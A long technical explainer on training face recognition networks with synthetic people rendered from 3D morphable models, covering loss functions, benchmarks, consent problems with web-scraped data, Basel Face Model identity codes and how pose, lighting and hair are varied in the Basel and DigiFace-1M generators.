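# Training face recognition on synthetic people rendered from 3D morphable models, and the risk that networks memorise identity-specific cues

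## How face recognition networks are trained and tested, and why synthetic people are used

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it to check travellers' identities, and police forces use it to search galleries of photographs. Today's systems use neural networks trained on large collections of face images, each labelled with the person it shows. Researchers took the photographs in most of these collections from the web, usually without asking the people in them.

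Face recognition networks can also be trained on pictures of invented people, either instead of photographs or alongside them. A 3D morphable model, a statistical model built from 3D scans of real heads, turns a list of numbers into the shape and colour of a face. A graphics program can then render that invented person, called a synthetic identity, from many angles and under many lights, with the same label on every picture. Training optimises the network to tell these invented people apart, but the tests measure how well it compares real people who were never in its training data. This creates a risk that the network will rely on cues that stay constant across one person's pictures, such as a particular skin texture, and gain little ability to compare real people.

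### From image to embedding

A face recognition network maps a cropped face image $x$ to a vector $f(x)$ with a fixed number of entries, called the embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used 128 entries; 512 is now common. The vector is usually scaled to length one, so each face becomes a point on a sphere. Training should bring the points of one person close together and keep the points of different people apart.

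Verification is the one-to-one question of whether two images show the same person. (Identification, the one-to-many question, searches a gallery for the best match.) To verify a pair, the system computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{f(x_1)\cdot f(x_2)}{\|f(x_1)\|\,\|f(x_2)\|},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors, and answers "same person" if the result reaches a threshold $t$. Some papers use the squared distance between the points instead. For vectors of length one that distance equals $2-2\cos\theta$, so the two tests are the same. In an example that Schroff and colleagues give, with faces under varied pose and lighting, a squared distance of 1.1 separates all the matching pairs from the others, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.45.

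### Two training objectives

The triplet loss works on the distances directly. Each training example consists of an anchor image $x^a$, a positive image $x^p$ of the same person and a negative image $x^n$ of someone else. Schroff and colleagues minimise

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\|^2-\|f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\|^2+\alpha\Big]_+ ,$$

where $N$ is the number of triplets, $\alpha$ is a margin (0.2 in their work) and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the negative lies farther from the anchor than the positive does by at least $\alpha$. Most random triplets reach that state early and then teach the network nothing, so the choice of triplets matters a great deal. The hardest negatives can make the network collapse to the same output for every image. Schroff and colleagues therefore preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther away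 than the positive but still inside the margin, and looked for them within batches of about 1,800 images.

The second objective treats training as classification. The network gets a final layer, the softmax head, with one output for each person in the training set, and has to name the person in each image. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, added a margin to this scheme, and their loss is still among the most widely used:

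$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]\big)\Big) .$$

$N$ is the number of images in the batch, and $y_i$ is the correct person for image $i$. The head stores a weight vector $W_j$ of length one for each training person $j$, and the inner sum runs over everyone except the correct person. The angle between the image's embedding and $W_j$ is $\theta_j$. The scale $s$, set to 64, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle, and the margin $m$ is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees.

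The margin makes the training task harder than just identifying the person. Suppose an image lies 30 degrees from its own person's vector. The margin lowers that person's score from $64\cos 30°$, about 55, to $64\cos 58.6°$, about 33, which is also the score of any other person whose vector lies 58.6 degrees from the image. For the correct person to score highest, the image must be about 29 degrees closer to their vector than to anyone else's, so training pulls images of the same person into a tight cluster.

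Deng and colleagues compared the objectives by training the same network with each one on CASIA-WebFace, which holds about half a million web photographs of some 10,000 people. On a test that pairs frontal with profile views, ArcFace reached 95.56% accuracy, plain softmax 94.39% and the triplet loss 91.90%. Deng and colleagues invented ArcFace, and their training set was small for triplet training; FaceNet was trained on 100 to 200 million images. Still, margin-based softmax has since become the dominant choice.

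The head is the important part for synthetic training data. It holds one vector per training person. WebFace42M, one of the biggest public collections, has two million people, so at 512 numbers per person the head holds about a billion numbers, more than twenty times as many as a common 50-layer network that computes the embeddings. Developers discard the head after training. The people in the test have no vector in it, but the network must still compute useful embeddings for them.

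The softmax formula contains no term for people outside the training set. The loss falls whenever an image's embedding moves towards its own person's vector, whatever feature of the image made that possible. Schroff and colleagues objected to classification training on these grounds, writing that "one has to hope that the bottleneck representation generalizes well to new faces", where the bottleneck is the layer that supplies the embedding. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, likewise note that standard softmax does not explicitly enforce what recognition of unseen people requires. Networks trained on photographs have mostly generalised well. Deng and colleagues measured, for each person, the angle from the centre of that person's embeddings to the nearest other centre. It averaged 65.8 degrees for the training people and 66.6 degrees for the people in a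 separate test set. Whether networks trained on rendered people generalise as well has to be tested, including those trained with the triplet loss, since its triplets also come only from training people.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

A benchmark supplies a fixed list of image pairs, which are either mated (two images of the same person) or non-mated (images of two different people). Testers try to keep the benchmark's people out of the training data. Deng and colleagues removed overlapping identities before testing, and NIST's *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017) was designed to have no people in common with CASIA-WebFace and one other popular collection.

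Research on synthetic faces repeatedly uses seven benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy that Kim and colleagues list for a 50-layer network trained on CASIA-WebFace, the set of real photographs that synthetic training sets are usually compared with.

| Benchmark | What it stresses | Contents | Accuracy after training on CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | General web photographs | 13,233 images, 5,749 people | 99.38% |
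| CFP-FP | Frontal against profile views | 7,000 images, 500 people | 96.91% |
| CPLFW | Pose differences, with people from LFW | 11,652 images | 89.78% |
| AgeDB-30 | Age gaps of about 30 years | 16,488 images, 568 people | 94.50% |
| CALFW | Age gaps, with people from LFW | 12,174 images | 93.35% |
| IJB-B | Mixed stills and video, strict error rates | 1,845 people | not scored by accuracy |
| IJB-C | The same, with more people and more occlusion | 3,531 people | not scored by accuracy |

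Verification accuracy, the score for the first five benchmarks, is the share of pairs that the system classifies correctly. Most of these benchmarks have 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs in ten equal parts (CFP-FP has 3,500 of each). The tester picks the threshold that works best on nine parts, applies it to the tenth, repeats this until each part has been tested once, and averages the results.

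*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) no longer separates good systems from each other. An ArcFace network trained on 5.8 million photographs scored 99.83%, or about ten mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and the benchmark's home page lists seven mated pairs with wrong labels. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007), who built the benchmark, also warn on that page that it has very few children, no babies, relatively few women and little extreme pose or poor lighting.

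A system could also get some LFW pairs right by comparing apparent ages. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi et al., 2026) reports that the two photographs in a mated pair differ in age by 4.9 years on average, against 14.9 years in a non-mated pair. *Cross-Age LFW* (Zheng, Deng and Hu, 2017) uses mated pairs with large age gaps and non-mated pairs of the same gender and race, which brings both averages to about 16 years. Accuracy fell by 10 to 17% for the methods tested. The pose tests were once just as hard. When *Frontal to Profile Face Verification in the Wild* (Sengupta et al., 2016) introduced the CFP images, people matched frontal to profile views with 94.57% accuracy and a deep network reached 84.91%. The best networks now exceed 99%.

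Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, which suits few real uses. A border gate that admits an impostor has failed more seriously than one that sends a traveller to a human officer. IJB-B and IJB-C therefore report two rates at a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{TAR}(t)=\frac{\text{mated pairs with }\cos\theta\ge t}{\text{all mated pairs}},\qquad \mathrm{FAR}(t)=\frac{\text{non-mated pairs with }\cos\theta\ge t}{\text{all non-mated pairs}} .$$

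The tester fixes the false accept rate (FAR), often at 0.01%, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports the true accept rate (TAR) at that threshold. This requires many non-mated pairs. IJB-C has 15,638,932 of them, so a rate of 0.01% allows about 1,560 false accepts. LFW has 3,000, so the same rate would allow less than one, which is too few to measure the rate. Each side of an IJB comparison is a template, a set of stills and video frames of one person that the system merges into a single embedding. In *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues (2017) write that such sets were also built because earlier collections contained only faces that a standard face detector had found, which excluded many difficult poses, occlusions and lighting conditions.

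Training data also strongly affect results on the strict measure. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, the best true accept rate on IJB-C, at a false accept rate of 0.01%, is 89.84% with CASIA-WebFace and 97.99% with the 42 million photographs of WebFace42M. Gains flatten out at about that size, but developers concluded that they should collect more people and more pictures, which they could find on the web.

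### The trouble with photographs from the web

Consent is the first difficulty. A face image processed to identify someone is biometric data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts in a special category with strict conditions. Boutros, Struc and colleagues explain in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2023) that anyone who handles such data needs a specific exemption, must keep records of the processing and must assess its impact. Illinois has its own biometric privacy statute. Borsukiewicz and colleagues add that many datasets cannot be redistributed once privacy or consent requirements change, so later researchers cannot repeat the original experiments.

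The creators of MS-Celeb-1M (about 10 million images of 100,000 celebrities) and VGGFace2 (3.3 million images) have retracted both datasets. In the 2023 overview by Boutros and colleagues, six of the eleven once-public training sets of real faces, including CASIA-WebFace, were no longer accessible. Researchers still use both retracted datasets. Several of the 24 networks that Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested in 2026 were trained on VGGFace2 or on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M.

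The labels are unreliable as well. Nobody can check millions of photographs by hand, so the name attached to an image often comes from a web search or from an algorithm that groups similar faces. Errors occur even in carefully curated sets such as IJB-C, whose change log records people who appeared under two names, and "chimeric" subjects, which its curators removed. When Deng and colleagues corrected the labels in MegaFace, which tests whether a network can find a person's photograph among a million others, the same network's identification rate rose from 81.03% to 98.35%.

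Face datasets collected from the web also over-represent the people who appear most often in online photographs. Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, report that CASIA-WebFace is 84.5% Caucasian, 11.3% African, 2.6% Asian and 1.6% Indian, and that 41.1% of it is women.

Using synthetic people resolves some of these problems better than others. The label of a rendered picture is correct because the program draws each face from a specified invented person. The designer can also choose the population, within the range the face model covers. Consent is less simple, because most synthetic datasets contain faces generated by neural networks that were trained on photographs. Of the eight synthetic training sets that Kim and colleagues compare, five used CASIA-WebFace to train the generator, and a sixth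 used WebFace42M. Almost all evaluation also still depends on real faces. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that two of twelve synthetic datasets could rank networks about as consistently as the real benchmarks do, but they needed the real benchmarks to make that comparison.

Consent is easier to establish for rendered faces because they are made from 3D scans, which researchers typically take in a laboratory with the explicit agreement of the people scanned. Relatively few scans are needed. DigiFace, the best-known rendered training set, contains 110,000 invented people built from 511 scans. However, networks trained on it alone still recognise real faces less accurately than networks trained on photographs.

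## What defines a synthetic person: the morphable model and its identity code

A training set needs a rule for which pictures share a label. Two photographs share a label if they show the same human being, though this can be hard to establish. An invented person has no body to check against, so rendered pictures share a label if the program made them from the same identity code, the list of numbers that a 3D morphable model turns into a head. This rule does not guarantee that people would see the same person in pictures from one code, or different people in pictures from different codes.

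### From scans to coefficients

The method goes back to Blanz and Vetter's *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces* (1999), which starts with laser scans of real heads. Each scan records the position and colour of many points on the skin. Averaging two raw scans would be meaningless, because the thousandth point might lie on the nose of one head and on the cheek of the other. Blanz and Vetter therefore brought the scans into point-to-point correspondence by rearranging the points so that a given point number marks the same spot, such as the left corner of the mouth, on every head. They did this with optical flow, an algorithm that estimates how the parts of one image must shift to match another.

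Correspondence makes it possible to calculate with faces. For example, a halfway blend of two heads has its nose in the right place. Egger, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *3D Morphable Face Models*, a survey of the field's first twenty years, contrast this with the older Eigenfaces method, which treated a photograph as a list of grey levels. Changing an Eigenface coefficient makes features fade in and out instead of moving them, so no single number controls the distance between the eyes. The morphable model also keeps shape separate from colour, and both separate from lighting and camera position, which the graphics program adds later.

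If there are $m$ scans with $n$ points each, the coordinates of scan $j$ form one long vector $S_j=(x_1,y_1,z_1,\dots,x_n,y_n,z_n)$, and the colours of the same points form another, $T_j$. Subtracting the average shape $\bar S$ from each $S_j$ gives that head's deviation from the average. Principal component analysis then finds directions of variation, called components. The first, $s_1$, is the direction along which the heads differ most, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. The second, $s_2$, is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to $s_1$, and so on. A component rarely corresponds to a single feature and can move every point on the head at once, for example widening the jaw as the brow drops. Since the deviations sum to zero, $m$ scans yield at most $m-1$ components.

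The same analysis of the colours gives components $t_i$ with standard deviations $\tau_i$. A new face is then the average plus a weighted sum of components:

$$S=\bar S+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\alpha_i\,\sigma_i\,s_i,\qquad T=\bar T+\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\beta_i\,\tau_i\,t_i .$$

The coefficients $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ measure how far a head lies from the average along each component, in standard deviations across the scanned people. A head with $\alpha_1=2$ lies two standard deviations from the average along the first shape component. To create a person, the program draws each coefficient independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Setting them all to zero gives the average face.

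Building such a model takes a lot of work, and ten years passed before anyone released one to the public. Paysan, Knothe and colleagues published the first, the Basel Face Model, in 2009 in *A 3D Face Model for Pose and Illumination Invariant Face Recognition*. They wrote that other researchers had turned to less powerful models because those were easier to build. The Basel model comes from scans of 200 adults, so it has 199 shape components and 199 colour components (papers usually call colour "texture"). An identity code in this model is a list of 398 numbers.

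Blanz and Vetter had earlier used such codes to recognise real people. In *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*, they searched for the coefficients, pose and lighting whose rendering best matched a photograph, then used the shape and colour coefficients to represent the person. To make training data, the designer reverses this procedure by starting from the code and rendering the pictures.

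### How far apart random people lie

The natural measure of how much two synthetic people differ is the Euclidean distance between their codes. For random codes, simple arithmetic gives its typical size. The squared length of a code $c$ is the sum of 398 squared coefficients, each with an expected value of one, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2=398,\qquad \|c\|\approx\sqrt{398}\approx 19.95 .$$

A random face therefore lies about 19.95 standard deviations from the average face. Each coefficient is still of ordinary size, but the distance is large because it combines so many of them. The distance varies little from face to face. Its standard deviation is about 0.7, so about 95% of random faces lie between 18.5 and 21.4 from the average. Random draws practically never land near the average face, even though it has the highest probability density.

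For two random people $c$ and $c'$, the difference in each coefficient has a variance of two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c-c'\|^2=2\times 398=796,\qquad \|c-c'\|\approx 28.2 .$$

About 95% of pairs of identity codes are between 26 and 30 apart, and the angle between two codes, measured from the average face, is almost always within a few degrees of 90. By this measure, a random population has hardly any lookalikes.

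The measure is misleading in that it gives every coefficient the same weight. The first ten shape components describe the largest differences between real heads, but they supply only 5% of the expected squared distance in shape. Differences in the last components may not be visible. Walter and Bex (2024), in *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination*, measured how visible each shape component is. They showed participants grids of nine pairs of Basel faces and asked them to click the pairs that showed different people. The two faces in each pair either had identical codes or differed in one shape coefficient. For components 1 to 10, the coefficient had to differ by 3.76 standard deviations on average before participants reported different people. For components 41 to 50 it had to differ by 10.87, and for components 151 to 199, which only two people tested, by 14.67.

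Two random people differ by more than 3.76 in a given coefficient less than 1% of the time. If they look different, it is usually because many small differences add up. Walter and Bex found that these differences combine roughly as Euclidean distance predicts. When two neighbouring coefficients among the first ten changed together, the threshold fell by a factor of 1.396, close to the predicted $\sqrt2$. If the same rule held for all 199 shape components, with each difference measured against its own threshold, two random faces with identical colouring would lie about two thresholds apart, and the first ten components would supply almost a third of the squared difference instead of 5%. This extrapolates a long way from a few dozen students at most, but it suggests that random codes usually give visibly different heads. It also means that two pairs of synthetic people at the same code distance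 can differ a good deal in how alike they look, depending on which coefficients differ most.

Two heads can look different without looking like different people, though, just as two photographs of a friend can. In Walter and Bex's grids, the pairs without a difference were identical images, so participants could do well by clicking every pair in which they noticed any change, whether or not the heads looked like different people.

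### When observers see two people

Jozwik, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2022), in *Face dissimilarity judgments are predicted by representational distance*, asked participants for both judgments in one task. They built 232 pairs of Basel faces by combining eight code lengths, evenly spaced from 0 to 40, with eight angles between the two codes, from 0 to 180 degrees. Each of the 28 combinations of two non-zero lengths appears at all eight angles, which gives 224 pairs. The other eight pairs include the average face, whose code has zero length and therefore no direction from which to measure an angle.

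Twenty-six participants each used a large touchscreen to drag pairs of faces up or down according to how different the two faces looked, with eight pairs per trial. An example pair of identical faces marked the bottom of the scale, and a pair 80 apart, on opposite sides of the average, marked the top. Participants then placed a horizontal line below which they considered a pair to show the same person. They judged every pair over 29 trials.

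Participants' dissimilarity judgments were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.80 between participants and 0.85 between two sessions of the same participant. Code distance predicted these judgments closely, with a fit of 0.82 for a straight line and 0.86 for an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at both ends because participants hardly distinguished between small distances, or between very large ones, and were most sensitive in the middle. Fifteen of the participants judged new faces with the same lengths and angles six months later, and their judgments followed the same curve.

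Code distance also predicted whether participants saw one person or two, marginally better than the angle between the codes or the difference in their lengths. The distance at which this judgment changes matters for synthetic training data. If it is well below 28.2, almost any two random codes will look like two people. If it is near or above 28.2, a dataset will contain many pairs of labels for faces that observers would take for the same person. Jozwik and colleagues plot this threshold but do not state it as a distance. They report that moderately different faces often passed for one person, and that the threshold lay close to the point where the curve flattens out at the top. Since 28.2 is only about a third of the way up a scale that runs to 80, some pairs of random synthetic people may well look like the same person.

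There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold is a fixed property of human vision. Jozwik and colleagues note that very dissimilar pairs on the screen can make moderately dissimilar ones look alike. Their faces were also unlike a random population. None of the eight code lengths they used falls between 18.5 and 21.4, where nearly all random faces lie, and about half of the pairs were more than 30 apart, farther than almost any two random people. Some of the faces far from the average looked like caricatures. Observers who saw only ordinary random faces might set the threshold much lower. The single line also forced judgments of similarity and identity to agree, since no participant could call one pair very different but the same person and another pair similar but two people.

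Every face in the experiment looked straight ahead under the same light, which made it hard to tell whether code distance has any special connection with human judgment. GIST, a simple summary of the edges and contrasts in an image, predicted the judgments about as well as code distance did, and so did several neural networks. The predictions of all the models that Jozwik and colleagues compared correlated with each other at 0.81 on average. When only identity changes, a larger difference in the code also means a larger difference in the pixels. A frontal view may also make the comparison easier for people. When Walter and Bex turned the faces slightly to stop participants comparing them point by point, the thresholds rose.

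In a larger, more recent experiment, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) collected similarity judgments from 864 people, a third of whom saw pairs of Basel faces from two different viewpoints. They used these judgments to compare six neural networks, including one trained to estimate the Basel coefficients from a picture. All six predicted the judgments about equally well for randomly chosen frontal faces. The network trained on the coefficients was one of the two best for turned heads and for pairs chosen to make the networks disagree. This is evidence that what the code describes still matters to observers when the viewpoint changes, although the researchers tested features inside the network, not code distance.

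A single threshold also assumes that steps of the same size look equally large from any starting face and in any direction. Jozwik and colleagues found this to be approximately true. The correlation between sessions fell from 0.85 to about 0.77 when the faces changed but the lengths and angles did not, and part of that drop may be due to the six months between sessions. *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination* reports a clearer departure from this assumption. Its 40 participants judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person as the faces moved away from 240 starting identities, and their sensitivity depended on both the starting identity and the direction. Those faces came from Arc2Face, a generative neural network, and the distances were angles between embeddings, so the result may not apply to Basel codes. Still, no study has established a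 single code distance beyond which two synthetic faces always look like different people.

Another problem is that the model's 200 scans come from people whom Jozwik and colleagues describe as disproportionately white and relatively young. A coefficient of one means one standard deviation within that group, so the distances reflect how those people differ from each other.

### Expression that looks like identity

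So far the code has described a head at rest. Later morphable models add a second set of components for facial expression:

$$f=\mu+M_{\mathrm{id}}\,\alpha_{\mathrm{id}}+M_{\mathrm{exp}}\,\alpha_{\mathrm{exp}} .$$

Here $f$ is the shape of the head, $\mu$ is the average shape, and the columns of $M_{\mathrm{id}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{exp}}$ are the identity and expression components. The label depends only on $\alpha_{\mathrm{id}}$, while $\alpha_{\mathrm{exp}}$ can change from picture to picture. This separates identity from expression cleanly only if the two sets of components deform the face in different ways. Egger, Sutherland and colleagues (2021) showed in *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models* that the two sets overlap heavily.

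They tested the 2017 version of the Basel model, the FLAME model, which a different team built from other 3D scans, and LeMoMo, a model learned from ordinary images and videos. They drew random heads with random expressions from each model, then tried to reproduce every head with the identity components alone and with the expression components alone. The identity components reproduced expressions well. The expression components were more limited but could still recover features that a person's bones should determine. Neither reconstruction needed especially improbable coefficients. The overlap also appeared when only the first two components of one set varied, so it is not confined to the small, noisy components at the end of the list.

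The scans explain part of this effect, because hardly anyone can hold a perfectly neutral face. The researchers who first added expressions to the Basel group's model in 2008 had already noticed some smiles in the identity components. But the effect appears in all three models, despite their different origins, and Egger and colleagues suspect that the ways one face moves really do resemble the ways faces differ. For example, a mouth that turns up slightly can be smiling or at rest, depending on the person.

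The consequences are easiest to quantify for someone who has a 3D head and wants to recover the code. Take all shapes within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a given head, and call this set $A$. Each shape in $A$ corresponds to some combination of identity and expression coefficients. Egger and colleagues proved that the volume of these combinations obeys

$$\text{volume of coefficients}\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\sin\theta_i},$$

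where $k$ is the number of components in the smaller of the two sets and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the principal angles between the space of identity shapes and the space of expression shapes. If all the angles are 90 degrees, the product is one and the two kinds of change are independent. A single angle of 10 degrees multiplies the volume by 5.8, and two of them multiply it by 33. A tiny error in measuring the head then leaves a wide range of possible identities.

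Knowing which coefficients are likely does not always show whether a face's shape comes from identity or expression. When Egger and colleagues fitted the Basel model to photographs from *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, they got very similar faces whether they let identity, expression or both vary. For some photographs, the fits that varied only one were nearly as probable as the fit that varied both.

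The program that renders a synthetic person avoids this difficulty because it starts from the coefficients. But the image may not contain enough information to determine its identity label. One person with a strong expression can have almost the same head shape as another person at rest, and the network must then learn to separate two nearly identical shapes. Egger and colleagues examined only shape, but the identity code also includes skin colour, which can still distinguish the two people.

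### Weight and age

A change in weight causes a different problem because weight is part of the identity code itself. On the web page for their 1999 paper, Blanz and Vetter show a face reconstructed from one photograph and then altered to gain weight, lose weight, frown or smile. Viewers still see the same person, but a dataset that gave a new label to every new set of shape coefficients would label the heavier version as a different person.

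The Basel model comes with directions along which the age, weight, height and gender of the scanned people vary most strongly. A designer could change a synthetic person's age by moving their identity code along the age direction and keeping the same identity label. However, that direction comes from comparing older people with younger ones rather than following the same people over decades. It gives the average difference between age groups, which is a poor guide to how a particular face will age.

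Jozwik and colleagues suggest that their participants were generous in judging two faces to be the same person because they imagined how a person might look after ageing, tanning or losing weight. If so, a person in the ordinary sense corresponds to a region of codes, and a dataset that gives each person a single code covers only one point in that region.

Bae, Hewitt and colleagues (2022), who introduced the DigiFace-1M dataset, say that their program cannot render the same person at different ages. They imitate ageing to some extent by changing the hair, which tends to become greyer, sparser and thinner over the years, but the skin and the shape of the head do not age.

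### Whether hair belongs to the person

Basel-type morphable models produce heads without hair, so dataset designers have to decide how to handle it. Bae and colleagues define an identity as a unique combination of facial geometry, skin texture, eye colour and hair style. Only the geometry comes from a statistical model. Artists made the hair styles, and the skin textures come from a library based on 208 scans. Each texture includes the skin's unlit colour and fine surface relief. The identity code therefore consists of coefficients for the geometry and a few choices from a catalogue.

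Taken literally, this definition treats a person before and after a haircut as two people. This matters mainly for pictures that share a label, since each new identity gets a new head shape as well. Within one identity, Bae and colleagues randomly vary the colour, density and thickness of the hair and sometimes mirror it from left to right, but they keep the style unless a hat or other headwear would cut through the hair.

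Bae and colleagues argue that most people keep a similar hair style, which makes it "an important cue for the person's identity", and that randomising it makes the training task unnecessarily difficult. The network would have to ignore information that is often useful. Their view is sensible for photographs taken within the same few months, since two pictures with similar faces and the same unusual haircut are more likely to show one person.

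One objection to fixing each synthetic person's hair style is that real people cut their hair, grow it or tie it back. The rule also covers facial hair, so a synthetic man with a full beard normally keeps it in every picture, although a real man can shave his off in minutes. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that hair style can change but treat such changes as exceptions. They are surely common over the age gaps of about 30 years in the AgeDB-30 benchmark. Varying the colour while fixing the style also reverses what many people do over short periods, when they keep their natural hair colour but change the cut.

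It is unclear how much the choice matters. The network receives a face crop that removes some head hair but leaves beards in the middle of the picture. Bae and colleagues measured how accuracy changed when they varied accessories, pose and the number of skin textures, but they published no such comparison for hair style. The rule therefore rests on their argument about what most people do.

Tests of human face recognition have had the same problem. Two of the most widely used tests for prosopagnosia, the inability to recognise faces, drew criticism partly because people could recognise the hair and clothing in the pictures. Walter and Bex cite this as one reason later tests replaced these two.

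## Controlled nuisance variation: what changes between pictures of the same synthetic person

Once a designer has fixed a person's identity code, the graphics program still needs an expression, a head pose, a light, a camera and a background before it can produce a picture. Picture $j$ of person $i$ is a function of all of these:

$$x_{ij}=R(c_i,\;e_{ij},\;p_{ij},\;\ell_{ij},\;k_{ij},\;b_{ij}),\qquad y_{ij}=i .$$

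$R$ is the renderer, $c_i$ is the identity code, and the other inputs are expression, pose, light, camera and background, in that order. The code has only the index $i$ because it stays the same in every picture of the person. The other inputs can vary between pictures without changing the label $y_{ij}$, and researchers call this nuisance variation.

In *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias To Face Recognition*, Kortylewski, Egger and colleagues (2018) considered this separation the main advantage of morphable models over generative networks, because a designer can change any one input and leave the rest alone. Photographs rarely allow this, since two web photographs of one person from different angles usually also differ in light, background and date.

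### Independent draws

Any feature that helps to name a training person lowers the loss, even one outside the face. If a designer gave each of 10,000 people their own background, the network could name all of them from the background alone. To prevent this, the program should draw the nuisance values from the same distribution for everyone. Writing $z$ for all the nuisance values of a picture, the condition is $P(z\mid i)=P(z)$, and Bayes' rule then gives

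$$P(i\mid z)=\frac{P(z\mid i)\,P(i)}{P(z)}=P(i).$$

The pose, light and background therefore carry no information about who the person is. If a dataset has 10,000 people and the same number of pictures of each, guessing the person from these nuisance values alone is right once in 10,000 tries on average. The nuisance values may still depend on each other. For example, a program can match the light to the background, as long as it does so in the same way for every person.

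The condition describes the distribution, but a dataset is only a finite sample from it. A person with five pictures may by chance appear in dim light in four of them, while a person with 100 will appear in a fair mixture of lighting. How often the program draws each nuisance value also matters. If it decides at random once per person who wears glasses, the decision is independent of the identity code, but anyone given glasses wears them in every picture, which helps distinguish them from other people. The program therefore needs to draw a new nuisance value for each picture, or at least several per person.

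### The Basel generator

In *Training Deep Face Recognition Systems with Synthetic Data*, Kortylewski, Schneider and colleagues (2018) released a generator built on the 2017 Basel Face Model. For each picture of a random person, it draws an expression from a normal distribution, then draws the lighting, pose and background.

The light is the most elaborate part. The generator treats skin as a perfectly matte surface, whose brightness depends on its direction relative to the light but not on the position of the camera. It describes the light with spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns over all directions. At a point where the skin faces direction $\mathbf u$ and has unlit colour $a_q$ in colour channel $q$ (red, green or blue), the rendered colour is

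$$I_q=a_q\sum_{m=1}^{9}L_{qm}\,Y_m(\mathbf u).$$

$Y_1$ is constant and represents even light from all sides. The next three patterns make one side brighter than the other, and the last five add somewhat finer differences. Each picture has nine coefficients $L_{qm}$ for each of three channels, or 27 numbers in total. Because the formula uses only the direction the skin faces, the nose casts no shadow on the cheek and the forehead never shines.

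Drawing the 27 lighting coefficients freely could produce light that never occurs in reality. The generator therefore draws them from the Basel Illumination Prior, a distribution estimated from 14,348 photographs of real faces. These photographs supply only the lighting, but they mean the pipeline uses data from more people than the volunteers who consented to be scanned.

The head turns to vary the pose while the camera stays still. Kortylewski and colleagues drew yaw (turning left or right) evenly between -90 and 90 degrees, pitch (nodding) between -30 and 30, and roll (tilting towards a shoulder) between -15 and 15. They chose the wide yaw range because web photographs are mostly frontal. Behind each head, the program places a random image from a public collection of textures. The backgrounds change often so that the network learns to ignore them, and they do not resemble real settings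 such as streets or offices. The resulting dataset has a million pictures, 100 for each of 10,000 people.

### The DigiFace-1M pipeline

The DigiFace-1M pipeline starts from an identity code that already includes the hair style. Bae and colleagues then drew clothing for everyone from a digital wardrobe and added make-up, glasses and headwear with a probability of 15% each, and face-wear such as masks with a probability of 1%. Hands in front of the face and a second face in the picture each had a probability of 1%. If the draws are independent, about 61% of the outfits have no make-up, glasses, headwear or face-wear.

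For each outfit the program renders several pictures with new expressions, head poses, environments and cameras. An environment is a panoramic photograph that records the brightness arriving from every direction, and it supplies both the light and the background, so the two always match. The camera moves around the head. Its horizontal angle follows a normal distribution centred on the frontal view and cut off at 90 degrees to either side, where the density is a thousandth of its frontal value. The spread follows from

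$$e^{-90^2/2\sigma^2}=10^{-3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma\approx 24^\circ .$$

The vertical angle follows the same rule with a limit of 30 degrees, which gives a spread of about 8 degrees. DigiFace pictures are thus much more frontal than the Basel ones. About 1% of them have a yaw of more than 60 degrees, compared with a third of the Basel pictures. The program also shifts the face within the camera's field of view, which adds perspective distortion.

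Cycles, a path-tracing renderer, then computes the picture. *Methodology for Building Synthetic Datasets with Virtual Humans* (Basak, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) explains that path tracing follows light as surfaces reflect, refract and absorb it, while the faster alternative works on pixels and is less accurate. Rendering the full dataset of 1.22 million pictures took 300 graphics processors about ten days, or roughly three and a half minutes of processor time per picture. Finally, the program crops the face, scales it to 112 by 112 pixels and aligns it using the true positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which are available even when those features are hidden.

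Bae and colleagues rendered the dataset in two parts. The first has 10,000 people, each with four outfits and 18 pictures per outfit. The second has 100,000 people, each with one outfit and five pictures, and was added to get many more people with relatively little rendering. The second part therefore has the weakness described above. About 15,000 of its people wear glasses in every picture, and the rest never do. Even in the first part, slightly more than half of the people never wear glasses, since $0.85^4\approx0.52$.

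### What pose variation is worth

Both teams measured the value of pose variation by restricting it. In 2018 Kortylewski and colleagues rendered a second version of their dataset with yaw limited to ±35 degrees and everything else unchanged, then trained a FaceNet-type network on each version with the triplet loss. Limiting yaw lowered accuracy from 0.801 to 0.706 on LFW and from 0.893 to 0.755 on Multi-PIE, a laboratory collection whose head poses are spread evenly from one profile to the other. On IJB-A, a predecessor of IJB-C, the true accept rate fell from 0.625 to 0.405 at a lenient false accept rate of 10%.

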